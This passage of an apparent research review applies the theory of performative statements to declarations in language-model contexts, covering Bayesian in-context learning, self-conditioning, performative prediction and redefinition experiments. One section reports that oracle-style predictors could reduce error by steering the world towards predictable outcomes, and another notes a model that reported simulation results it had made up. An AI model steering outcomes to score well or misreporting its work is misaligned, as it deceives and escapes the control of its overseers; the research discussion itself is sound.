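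The scheme is plausible but largely untested. Marti and Gond criticise earlier research for studying only successful theories, yet both historical cases to which they apply their own scheme are successes. One is a set of nineteenth-century theories that treating workers well makes factories more productive. Without failed theories for comparison, it is hard to tell which of the six conditions are necessary.

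### Causing and constituting

The philosopher Uskali Mäki (2013) objects in *Performativity* to calling any of this performative. He points out that saying "I promise" constitutes a promise rather than causing one. Publishing an option formula can only help cause a market in which prices follow it, because people must first learn the formula, calculate with it and trade. Mäki adds that Barnesian performativity comes in degrees, whereas a promise to pay 100 euros is a promise to pay exactly that amount.

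Ortmann, in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?*, accepts that the distinction matters but thinks Mäki draws too narrow a conclusion from it, since Austin also counted perlocutions among the things people do with words. Ortmann also criticises MacKenzie's grades of performativity. If traders are part of the market, a change in the formula they use is already a change in the market, so the boundary between generic and effective performativity is unclear.

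Ortmann instead proposes three types, based on how far a statement affects the thing it refers to. A statement is generically performative if it has any effect on the world. For example, "Pluto is not a planet" has changed textbooks, though not Pluto itself. A statement is reflexively performative if it changes the thing it refers to and so becomes truer or falser, as "the bank is unstable" does when it starts a bank run. It is constitutively performative if it creates the thing it refers to, as "I resign" creates a resignation.

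Applying the typology requires specifying what a statement is about, which can change how we classify a familiar case. Ortmann suggests that the option formula may never have been about real markets. It may only state which price would be rational under certain assumptions, which remains true whatever traders do. In that case, its spread was generic performativity at most. Black and Scholes themselves treated the formula both as a guide for traders and as a description to test against market data.

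The same question arises for text in a language model's context. Suppose a document contains the false line "17 × 23 = 401", and the model copies 401 into its answer. The line has affected the output but is still false, because it is about arithmetic and the product is 391. The line "the next answer will be 401" would be self-fulfilling, because it is about the output and the model would make it true by copying the number.

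Mäki's distinction also applies to stipulations. The declaration "Below, 'letter' means 'mouse'" may constitute a new meaning within a document, but whether the model then writes "letter" for the animal depends on the declaration's causal effect on the model. Experiments on output therefore measure reflexive performativity, even when the declaration is worded as a constitutive act.

### Does performativity need a conscious mind?

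The philosophical dispute over whether language models can perform speech acts has a counterpart in sociology. It began with a literature review, *The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025). Its main idea, which Caliskan explains in *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines*, is that theories, rankings and other representations can change four kinds of thing: devices, such as pricing software; actors, such as people who come to see themselves as members of a profession; other representations, such as the idea of "the economy"; and networks, such as the links between banks that share a standard.

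Curran criticised this account, and the reviewers replied in *Representation and performativity, distributed* (Caliskan, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2026). They argue that performativity need not rest on human intentions or on people's ability to reflect on how others describe them, because many performative processes now run through devices with no conscious understanding at the point of action, such as algorithmic pricing and automated credit. If a lender's software gives someone a poor credit score and automatically charges them more interest, the higher payments may push them into default and so confirm the score, even though nobody thought about the case.

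A defender of the opposing view could say that people designed the software and the borrower is a conscious person, so there are still minds at both ends of the process. The reply still establishes the narrower point that the step turning a description into an outcome does not require a mind. A language model that acts on a declaration could take that step whether or not it understands anything.

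### Three predictions for language models

None of these scholars was writing about declarations in a language model's context, so the following predictions rest on an imperfect analogy. A market consists of many people who watch each other for years, whereas a context usually has one reader, so most of Marti and Gond's conditions for winning people over have no direct equivalent. People who use an arbitrary formula in a market can also lose money to someone who profits from the error, but an ordinary conversation has no similar penalty for using "letter" for "mouse". Arbitrary declarations should therefore last longer in a context than arbitrary prices do in a market, unless something outside the text, such as a program that has to run, exposes the mistake.

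A declaration should work only if the process that produces the output uses it. Black's price sheets had no effect on traders who didn't use them, and a definition in the context may have little influence on the next token. A model that replies "Understood" but keeps to the old meaning has not used the definition, much as a manager may cite a theory without acting on it. To avoid circularity, researchers need to vary use separately from the result. They could place the same definition either in the glossary of the manual that a question is about or in the glossary of a different manual in the same context. The definition is present in both cases but applies to the question only in the first. If presence alone were enough, both placements should have about the same effect.

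A declaration should also succeed only where the output depends on what the model takes to be the case, and not on skill or on facts outside the text. "Takes to be the case" need not imply belief. It means that the output varies with what the context presents as true. "The hero's name is Anna" can easily come true of a story. "You will now prove this theorem" cannot come true if the proof is beyond the model, and "the file has reached the customer" cannot come true if nobody has sent the file. Let m be the highest probability of the announced output that any added text could achieve without supplying the answer. Then

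P(S | c, D) ≤ m.

The inequality holds by definition, but it highlights how much m differs between tasks. m is close to 1 for the hero's name and close to 0 for the impossible proof. It is also high for wrong answers, since a model that can solve a problem can usually get it wrong. Announcements of failure should therefore come true more easily than announcements of success, because announcing success can help only if the model was performing below its best.

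Some announcements should defeat themselves, so that

P(S | c, D) < P(S | c).

To undermine itself, a declaration must set off a reaction that works against it, as portfolio insurance may have done in 1987. A warning that the next answers will contain mistakes could lead a model to check its work and make fewer of them. A user might write the warning for that purpose, like someone who exaggerates a danger so that others will prevent it. An announced number, such as an expected error rate, stays accurate only if it is a fixed point, meaning a value that is still correct after the model reacts to it.

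The last two predictions can conflict. "The next answers will be wrong" describes an outcome that the model could easily produce but that its developers have trained it to avoid. The economics literature doesn't predict which influence will be stronger. That depends on how the model's training balances continuing the text fittingly against answering correctly.

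## Why would a text predictor do what a text says it will do?

Austin and the economists explained self-fulfilling statements through the behaviour of people, who accept procedures, hold positions and lose money on bad prices. When a program that predicts the next token produces output that fits a declaration, the explanation must be different. The most likely one is that declarations and text that fits them often occur together in the program's training data. For example, pages that use a word in an unusual sense usually follow a definition of it, and a story in which a character predicts disaster usually includes a disaster.

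### A declaration as evidence about the kind of text

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of regularity to explain in-context learning mathematically. In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in its context without any change to the model. For example, given the text "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody had explicitly trained it to learn from examples.

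In their account, every training document has a hidden "concept" that influences which words follow which. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that infers the concept from the text so far will predict the rest better. Its prediction is an average over all the concepts, weighted by their probability given the context:

P(output | context) = Σ P(output | concept, context) · P(concept | context).

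Bayes' rule supplies the weights. It multiplies a concept's probability before the context (the prior) by the probability of finding this context in documents with that concept:

P(concept | context) ∝ P(concept) · P(context | concept).

Xie and colleagues studied examples rather than declarations, but the formula applies to any text. A declaration raises the weight of the types of document where such declarations are common. If these documents usually go on to fit the declaration, the output becomes more likely to fit it too.

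Suppose a model is continuing a quiz with answers, and the context contains the line "the next answers will be wrong". The document might be a comedy sketch, in which the next answers would be wrong, or an ordinary answer key, in which they would be right. If the prior probability of a sketch is 0.2, the prior odds are 1 to 4. If the line is nine times as likely to appear in a sketch as in an answer key, it raises the odds to 9 to 4, which is a probability of 9/13, or about 0.69.

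Now suppose that an answer is wrong with probability 0.8 in a sketch and 0.05 in an answer key. Without the line, the probability that the next answer is wrong is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20.

With the line, it is

0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.05 = 0.57.

The line raises the probability of a wrong answer from 20% to 57%, and the calculation does not involve obedience, belief or understanding. A contrary sentence that is nine times more likely in answer keys divides the odds by nine and returns the probability to 20%.

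The size of the effect depends heavily on the prior. If only one such document in a hundred were a sketch, the same line would raise the probability of a wrong answer from about 6% to 11%. A line equally common in sketches and answer keys would have no effect.

This account differs from Austin's theory on what undoes a declaration. His theory implies that only an explicit retraction cancels a stipulation. For a Bayesian predictor, a casual use of "letter" in its old sense is also evidence, weighted by how much more likely that use is in one type of document than in another. Several such uses could therefore undo a definition as fully as a retraction. The formula also has no separate term for the speaker's standing, although a role label such as "system" can count as evidence if it was informative in training.

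Xie and colleagues proved that a predictor of this kind makes the best possible predictions as the number of examples grows, provided that it fits its training data perfectly, the right concept occurs in that data, and the examples distinguish this concept clearly enough from the others. The last condition is demanding because a list of examples can jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which biographies rarely do, so every example adds some misleading evidence along with the useful kind. They also trained small networks on artificial documents with hidden concepts. The networks learned from examples in their context, and the hidden concepts were crucial to this ability. But the proof concerns long lists of examples, so it doesn't guarantee that a declaration, which is often a single sentence, will be enough.

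A model does not have to work through Bayes' rule each time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as "amortized" inference, meaning that most of the computation is done once, in training, and the model then reuses the result. This learned shortcut works well for familiar tasks but carries over whatever assumptions the training data contained. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can produce Bayesian predictions from suitable internal states, but not that training leads it to do so. The paper connects this mode of prediction with tasks that a model memorised in training, so the model may have no stored pattern to use for a wholly unfamiliar kind of declaration.

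### How closely do models follow Bayes' rule?

The best quantitative support comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answered yes or no to questions about what it would say. The answers matched a personality that the model would not normally display, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. The researchers then measured how often the model's next answer matched this personality, and described the results with a simple formula for the log-odds:

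log-odds = b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the model's initial leaning, N is the number of examples, and γ is the weight of the first example. The exponent makes each example count for less than the one before. The researchers also altered the model's internal activations directly, which had the same effect as changing b. The full formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data.

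Because the formula adds up log-odds, the probability of the behaviour follows an S-shaped curve. It barely moves at first, rises quickly around the point where the two explanations are equally likely, and then levels off. The same sentence can have almost no effect in one context and a large effect in another that is already close to that point. But the experiment used demonstrations of a behaviour, and a single announcement might not work the same way. The formula also describes averages over many contexts better than it describes individual answers.

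Other models change their predictions in the right direction but not far enough. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models trained only to predict text. They compared, for example, the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" after "My favourite author is", with and without the earlier remark "I prefer reading social observers". They then used Bayes' rule to calculate how far the probabilities should have moved, based on the model's own estimates of how likely fans of each author were to make that remark. Across 6,460 such cases, the correlation between the actual and calculated changes reached 0.74 in the best model, and larger models did better. But in the ten models with tabulated figures, the changes were only 0.30 to 0.48 times as large as they should have been. The researchers do not know why,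 but suspect it is partly because the remarks were much less likely than the writers' names.

The table applies these findings to the invented quiz. It assumes α = 0.5 for the diminishing weight, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Text added to the quiz | Probability of a sketch | Probability of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 20% |
| The line, once | 0.69 | 57% |
| The line and an equally weighty contrary sentence | 0.20 | 20% |
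| The line twice, at full weight each time | 0.95 | 76% |
| The line twice, with diminishing weight | 0.85 | 69% |
| The line once, for a model that moves 0.48 times as far as it should | 0.42 | 36% |

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer behave differently. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models chose experiments one at a time and revised their expectations as results came in. All of them overreacted to new data on every dataset. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models identify invented proteins from test results and gave them every probability they needed. With reasoning off, the models' estimates soon went badly wrong, and the probability they finally gave the true answer was over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner's. With reasoning on, recent models computed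 the simpler cases almost exactly. Harder cases needed numerical simulation, and a model without access to code reported simulation results it had made up.

That experiment measures whether a model can solve a stated probability problem. A model that does this perfectly could still give a declaration too much or too little weight when continuing a text, because the text contains no instruction to calculate. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) found a similar gap in seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity from a conversation, but this did not reliably improve their forecasts of what would happen next. A model might likewise recognise that a document is a comedy sketch without fully adjusting its next answer.

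*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a fairly direct test of how much one contrary sentence can do. The researchers interrupted a model's reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence asserting that its second choice of action was the correct one. This moved the model towards that action, and a comparison with neutral sentences of similar form indicated that the content mattered more than the extra text. The effect was weaker later in the reasoning (correlation −0.44). The model's confidence in its current choice explained only a little of the variation once the researchers controlled for position. The quiz gives a sentence the same weight wherever it occurs, so the exact cancellation there is an idealisation.

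In an older study, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested how models up to GPT-4 respond to text they have produced themselves. Suppose a model reads the results of 50 coin flips and estimates the chance that a later flip lands heads. If it then invents 20 more flips and reads those too, its estimate should stay the same on average, because invented flips contain no new information about the coin. In tests of this kind, the models' estimates held steady over short runs of invented data but, in at least some settings, drifted over longer ones. Bayes' rule therefore only approximately describes what these models did, and the approximation worsened as they read more of their own output.

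### When a model reads its own words as evidence

Even a perfect Bayesian predictor can draw the wrong conclusion from its own words. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

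When the expert opens box 1, the model can infer that the prize is there and correctly predict with certainty that the expert will find it. When the model has to choose a box itself, it gives each a probability of ½, because the expert opened each box half the time. The software then picks one at random, say box 1. The words "box 1" are now in the model's context, exactly as they were when the expert chose, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty, although a random choice finds the frog half the time.

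The mistake is to condition on the choice when the correct operation is to intervene. Let a be the chosen box and θ the location of the prize. Conditioning treats a as something the model has observed, and so as evidence about θ:

P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1.

Intervening treats a as something the model has set, which the notation do(a) expresses:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = ½.

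The two lines differ only in the last factor. The expert's choice shows where the prize was because it depended on the location. The model's choice did not, so the probability of each location should remain ½. Ortega and colleagues call the error of treating the model's own choice as evidence a "self-delusion".

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the same error in ordinary text. A user asks who wrote a research paper, and a model without that information outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. In the training data, people who named an author had often looked at the paper, so their statements were good evidence. Once the model's guess is in the context, it looks just like one of those statements, and the model may continue as if Maxwell were the author.

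Whether this reading is a mistake depends on whether the action causes the fact inferred from it. Ortega and colleagues point out that if opening a box somehow placed the prize in it, it would be right to infer the prize's location from the choice of box. Declarations about the text itself often do cause what they declare. Writing "the hero's name is Anna" at the start of a story settles the hero's name, whereas writing "Maxwell" does not change who wrote the paper.

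A promise such as "I will list my sources at the end" lies between these cases. A person who writes it usually already plans to list sources, but a model may generate it without any plan. If the model then treats the sentence as a sign that this author lists sources, it becomes more likely to write a list, which makes the promise true. Even if the inference was unfounded, it can make itself correct because it is about text the model has yet to write, whereas repeating a false claim about the outside world doesn't make it true.

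A declaration that a user writes does not raise this problem, because it is a real observation. The problem also disappears if the context already contains whatever the expert knew. For example, if the context states where the prize is, conditioning and intervening give the same answer.

Douglas and colleagues identified a related error, in which a model treats its own first move as evidence of how competent it is. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, and opening with a heart wins half the time whatever the player does next. All other sequences lose. If a model learns from players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners in its training data opened with a heart, because few random players follow one diamond with two more. When asked to play like a winner, the model therefore opens with a heart two-thirds of the time,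 even though it would pick two more diamonds if it opened with one.

Douglas and colleagues proved for simplified settings, and confirmed with small models, that training a model on its own output reduces both errors. In the card game, each round of retraining on the model's own wins doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, raising the probability from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. They observe that developers already do something similar when they turn a text predictor into an assistant by rewarding its better replies. A modern assistant may therefore be less likely than a pure predictor to treat its own words as evidence. It takes experiments to determine how strongly a model's earlier output still affects its later output, an effect researchers call self-conditioning.

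### When is an announced probability right about its own effect?

The declarations so far announce that something will happen. Others announce how likely it is, for example "there is a 30% chance that the next answer is wrong". Let f(p) be the actual probability of a wrong answer when the context contains the announcement p. The announcement is accurate if

p = f(p),

that is, if p is a fixed point of f.

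*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the question of whether such a number has to exist to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because a forecast with enough authority would change the economy. In 1954, Herbert Simon answered him for election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him for prices. They showed that an accurate public forecast exists as long as the response to it is continuous, with no sudden jumps.

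Suppose a graph shows the announced probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal. The curve f starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and wherever it does, the announcement is accurate.

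Three invented curves show how much the effects of announcements can differ. In each case, someone announces a figure, measures what happens, announces the new figure in a fresh context, and keeps repeating the process.

| Response | Fixed points | Successive announcements |
|---|---|---|
| f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p | 0.2 | 0.80, 0.50, 0.35, 0.28, … towards 0.2 |
| f(p) = p²/(p² + (1−p)²) | 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.60, 0.69, 0.84, 0.96, … towards 1 |
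| f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p | 0.5 | 0.90, 0.18, 0.76, 0.30, … towards 0.5 |

With the first curve, an announcement influences the result, but not enough to make itself true. Announcing that 80% of the answers will be wrong leads to 50% being wrong. Each correction halves the remaining distance to 20%, so the process approaches 20% from any starting point.

The second curve exaggerates the announced probability because it squares the odds. An announcement of 60% leads towards 100%, and one of 40% leads towards 0%, and both of these extremes are self-confirming. An announcement of exactly 50% is also accurate, but it is a tipping point, so any deviation from it grows. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, constructed a similar curve for a newspaper that forecasts a bank run like the one in Merton's story. Its fixed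 points are 10%, 60% and 90%, with 60% as the tipping point. All three forecasts would be accurate if published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the newspaper should publish.

In the third curve, a warning reduces errors. If someone announces a 90% chance of error, the actual probability falls to 18%, perhaps because the model checks its answers. If they announce that errors are impossible, it rises to 90%. If they keep correcting the announcement to match the result, they overshoot in alternate directions, but by less each time, and the figures approach 50%.

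Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in an earlier paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, extended the idea from single announcements to whole predictive models. For example, a bank whose credit scores help cause defaults may retrain its scoring model on the resulting data. A model is "performatively stable" if it best fits the data produced by its own use, so retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if predictions influence the data weakly enough and the measure of error is suitably curved. The first and third curves in the table converge for a similar reason, since a change in the announcement always produces a smaller change in the outcome.

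### When no announcement is accurate

A response with a sudden jump may have no fixed point. Suppose that a warning works perfectly above 50% and has the opposite effect otherwise:

f(p) = 1 if p ≤ 0.5, and f(p) = 0 if p > 0.5.

An announcement of 50% or less makes the event certain, and a higher one makes it impossible, so every announcement is wrong. In the pencil argument, this is a curve that jumps over the diagonal without touching it. Farina and Perdomo (2026) discuss this example in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* and note that retraining on the latest outcome produces the endless sequence 0, 1, 0, 1.

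Jumps are common wherever people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. Pupils just below the threshold are more likely to graduate than pupils just above it, because only those below it get the help.

Farina and Perdomo restore a kind of stability by letting the forecaster vary the forecast at random. In the example, the forecaster could announce 50% half of the time and slightly more than 50% the other half. The event then happens in half of all cases, and no single figure would have fitted these outcomes noticeably better. They prove that a broad class of ordinary learning methods produces stable mixtures like this, no matter how people respond to the forecasts. But each announcement is still wrong about its own effect, so the result would not help someone who has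 to put one number in one context.

A language model's response can easily jump when an announcement changes slightly. The announcements "49%" and "51%" are different strings of tokens, and nothing guarantees that a model responds to them similarly. Software that always picks the most likely token also turns a gradual change in probability into an abrupt change in output. If the probability of a wrong answer rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the software switches from always giving the right answer to always giving the wrong one.

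### What the mathematics leaves out

These calculations leave out the training that makes assistants follow instructions and answer correctly. Either tendency can override what would be typical of a document.

If this training is described as a change in the priors, almost any result would fit the Bayesian account, since a researcher could choose suitable numbers afterwards. A fair test would fix the numbers first. Researchers could measure how often the behaviour occurs without the declaration, and how much more probability the model assigns to the declaration in text where the declared behaviour follows than in text where it does not. Imran and colleagues estimated the weight of their evidence in much this way. Researchers could then predict the declaration's effect before measuring it. If an assistant complied far more often than predicted, obedience could plausibly explain the difference.

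The fixed-point equation describes which announcements would be accurate, but ordinary next-token training does not search for them. In training, the model predicts text that has already been written, so its predictions cannot change that text. Suppose that many documents contain the sentence "there is an 80% chance that the next answer is wrong", and that the next answer is wrong in half of them. A model that fits this data well will produce wrong answers half of the time after that sentence. For this model, f(0.8) = 0.5, and training does not push the two numbers closer together.

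### Would predictors come to seek self-fulfilling predictions?

The situation changes if a system's predictions can affect the outcomes by which its developers judge it. Some researchers have proposed building "oracle" AIs, which would only answer questions and make forecasts, as a safer alternative to systems that act on their own. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, earlier work on oracles mostly tried to remove the predictions' influence, for instance by asking about imaginary worlds in which nobody reads them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the worry by noting that a system can reduce prediction error either by learning the existing pattern better or by steering the world towards a pattern that is easier to predict.

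Steering does not necessarily lead to self-fulfilling predictions, however. In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example, announcing a probability p of heads makes the actual probability f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p. An announcement of 75% is accurate. An announcement of 83% is too high, because it raises the actual probability only to 77%, but the average squared error still falls slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183, because the coin is more predictable. A system that minimised only this error would therefore overstate the probability of heads.

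Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the prediction with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, apart from predictions that rule out some outcome entirely. The result applies to smooth versions of the scoring rules that reward honesty when predictions have no influence. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring prediction and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. With only two outcomes, a rule can be designed to make the best prediction almost accurate, but it has to reward precision vastly more at some probabilities than at others.

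Retraining is more likely to lead to fixed points, where predictions confirm themselves. Each round fits the system to the latest data without accounting for how its next predictions will change the world, but repeated rounds can still settle on such predictions. The disagreement therefore depends largely on what the training rewards. Rewarding a system for the influence of its predictions gives it an incentive to steer outcomes, but usually not to predict them exactly. Repeated retraining may make its predictions exactly right without rewarding that influence. Language models could enter such a loop if developers trained them on text that earlier models had affected.

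Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a predictor of the second kind could be safer, because its forecasts would be honest and it would not choose among fixed points to serve a goal. The bank run example shows the limits of that safety. Under a standard squared-error score, an accurate forecast of a 90% chance of a run scores the same as an accurate forecast of 10%, and both score better than an accurate forecast of 60%. Retraining does not favor confident forecasts in this way, but if the newspaper's first forecast were 70%, repeated corrections would still move it to 90%.

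## Do models accept a stated change in what a word means?

A redefinition is the simplest declaration to test, because almost nothing outside the text can stop it from coming true. If an essay states that "letter" will mean "mouse", then within that essay it does, provided the reader accepts the change. Searle exempted definitions from the requirement that a declaration be backed by an office or institution. The model also needs no special skill, because it can write one common word as easily as another.

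### A redefinition followed by one more sentence

Goworek and Dubossarsky built their redefinitions from 10 nouns, 10 verbs and 10 adjectives. They tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which followed a redefinition such as "'letter' means 'mouse'" when nothing contradicted it, giving the redefined word an average probability of 59% and the ordinary word 2%.

The researchers then inserted one sentence between the redefinition and the text the model had to complete ("The cat chased the tiny gray"), without saying how it related to either. The table shows the four kinds of sentence with short examples.

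| Sentence after "'letter' means 'mouse'" | Relation to the redefinition | Effect on the word for the animal |
|---|---|---|
| "The letter eats crumbs." | Reinforcing: "letter" stands for the animal | Almost none |
| "The letter came by post." | Compatible: "letter" keeps its old sense | "Letter" becomes less likely, but "mouse" does not overtake it |
| "The mouse eats crumbs." | Competing: the animal keeps its old name | The preference reverses to "mouse" |
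| "The mouse came by post." | Contradicting: "mouse" stands for the thing in the envelope | The preference reverses to "mouse" |

Without a redefinition, the same sentences had very little effect. "The letter eats crumbs" raised the probability of "mouse" by about 5 percentage points and hardly changed that of "letter". An explicit statement gave a word a new meaning and one odd use did not, but one sentence was enough to overturn the explicit statement.

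Goworek and Dubossarsky repeated the test on 56 pairs with four other wordings and found the same overall pattern. In one wording, they told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it produced them. A model that followed this request exactly would have kept writing "mouse" for the animal, so instruction-following alone explains the result poorly.

### Meaning or repetition?

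Every redefinition mentions both words, so priming alone can make each of them more likely. To keep this out of their comparisons, Goworek and Dubossarsky measured the effect of each added sentence against a run with the same redefinition and the same completion task but no added sentence:

ΔP(word) = P(word | redefinition, sentence, task) − P(word | redefinition, task).

Both terms include any priming from the redefinition, so it cancels out. Priming from the added sentence does not cancel, so the reversals may have a simpler explanation. The added sentence contained "mouse" in both cases where the model switched to "mouse", and "letter" in both cases where it did not switch. Perhaps the redefinition made both words plausible names for the animal, and the model then repeated whichever had appeared last.

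Repetition alone cannot explain the results, because "The letter came by post" also repeats "letter" but made the word less likely. Still, Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their results do not separate a change of meaning from the effects of recent mention. Testing a sentence such as "The word 'mouse' has five letters" would help separate them, since it mentions the word without using it for the animal. If this sentence also reversed the preference, repetition would be the better explanation.

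A general tendency to obey the latest instruction is a less likely explanation. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models pairs of conflicting instructions. When both instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first one between 72% and 95% of the time. However, a remark about a mouse eating crumbs is not an instruction, so this finding doesn't rule out simple repetition.

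The experiment also covers only one mid-sized model, which had no chance to reason in writing before it answered. Larger models or models with different training may resolve the conflict differently. The 870 pairs reuse the same 30 words and the same completion sentences, so they are not 870 independent tests. The researchers measured only the next token, so the experiment doesn't show whether a redefinition lasts. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a model must keep up an unusual pattern of word use for a story of about 20 sentences.

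### Redefining π

Earlier research suggested that larger models would be worse at this. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which language models do worse as they grow. One of its 11 winning entries, Redefine, had 1,244 questions about redefined symbols and words. A typical one redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, offering 4 and 3 as answers. Human checkers agreed with the intended answer on every question they checked. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023) report that in every series of models they tested, the largest did worse than the smallest. They suspect that larger models rely more on their training and less on the prompt.

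Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, later tested Google's PaLM on the contest's 11 tasks. PaLM's largest version had taken about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. On six of the tasks, performance fell with size and then recovered. But on Redefine, accuracy fell steadily from 71.5% with 1 billion parameters to 44.1% with 540 billion, which is worse than guessing.

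With one worked example before the real question, the largest model scored 69.1%, and scores no longer declined with model size. When the example also included its reasoning, the largest model scored 71.4%. It could evidently use a redefinition, but often failed to when the redefinition was stated without an example.

Programming provides a stricter version of the same test, because a redefinition in code takes effect whether or not any reader accepts it. In Python, "len" measures length and "print" displays text, but the line "len, print = print, len" swaps them for the rest of the program. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) found that models given this line tended to continue with the usual meanings, which made the program wrong.

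In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) extended the Redefine task to 19 newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They redefined 15 constants, giving each either a new value (such as −10 for π) or the value of another constant (such as Planck's constant for π). They called an answer "anchored" if the model had answered correctly before the redefinition but failed to adopt the new value afterwards. The table shows the number of anchored answers out of 15 for three sizes of Meta's Llama answering in their own words.

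| Redefinition | Question | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | First digit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New value | Simple calculation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New value | Problem with several steps | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Swap | First digit | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Swap | Simple calculation | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Swap | Problem with several steps | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Stringli and colleagues conclude that larger models anchor more. In this model family, the pattern is clear only for the hardest questions, and their counting method may exaggerate it, because a small model that could not solve a problem in the first place cannot produce an anchored answer to it.

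Some of the hard questions are also ambiguous. One redefines π and then asks for the Earth's surface area. On a strict reading, the usual answer is still right, because the question does not contain the symbol π and changing what a symbol means does not change the size of the Earth. "What is π multiplied by 3?" is a fairer test of whether a model accepts the redefinition. On simple calculations like this, all three Llama models used the new value or at least did not use the old one.

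Leading models of 2026 still make a related mistake when they reason under invented laws of physics. They nearly always predict the right direction of change but often calculate its size with the real-world formula.

### When a codebook redefines its categories

Much larger failures occur in a practical setting. Social scientists often have a model sort texts into categories defined in a codebook. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, rearranged three codebooks so that every definition appeared under the wrong label. For example, the description of a march might appear under "rally". They counted how often a model chose the label that now had the definition that fits the text, and how often it chose the original label.

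Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the new definitions for 10.75% of reports of American protests and kept to the original labels for 55.80%. For sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 3.24% and 30.25%. Most of its other answers matched neither the new definitions nor the original labels. Llama-3.3-70B, tested on 200 documents from each collection, followed the new definitions for 24.5% of the protest reports and for none of the manifesto sentences.

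These rates are far below the 59% in Goworek and Dubossarsky's experiment, but the tasks differ. In the codebook task, a model has to classify a whole document correctly before its choice of label can show whether it accepted the new definitions. The codebooks also changed every definition at once, only by changing the label above each entry, without any notice that familiar words had new meanings. A reader could reasonably take such a codebook for a misprint. Still, Austin's theory suggested that stipulations would do well in codebooks because people expect to find definitions there, and that familiar format was evidently not enough.

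The labels on examples made a large difference. Mishra and colleagues added sample texts similar to the one the model had to classify, and scored its answers from 0 to 1 by how well they fit the new definitions. With the same definitions, Mistral's average score was between 0.02 and 0.03 when the examples kept their original labels, and between 0.49 and 0.70 when the labels matched the new definitions.

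This does not prove that the examples led the model to apply the definitions, because it may have taken its labels from the examples and made little use of the definitions. In tests with the original codebooks, a simple program that copied the most common label among the similar examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that examples brought on two of the three collections. Further training on texts that people had labelled did not reliably help models follow new definitions either. It made two models stick more closely to the original labels on all three collections, but only one of them improved slightly at following new definitions, and only on one collection.

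### A stated rule against repeated examples

If examples can make a definition effective, they should also be able to undermine one. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested something close to this with 13 models. A user told the model to answer every question in a certain way, such as always with "USA". The researchers then inserted up to 50 exchanges in which the assistant answered "EU" instead, and checked what the model did next.

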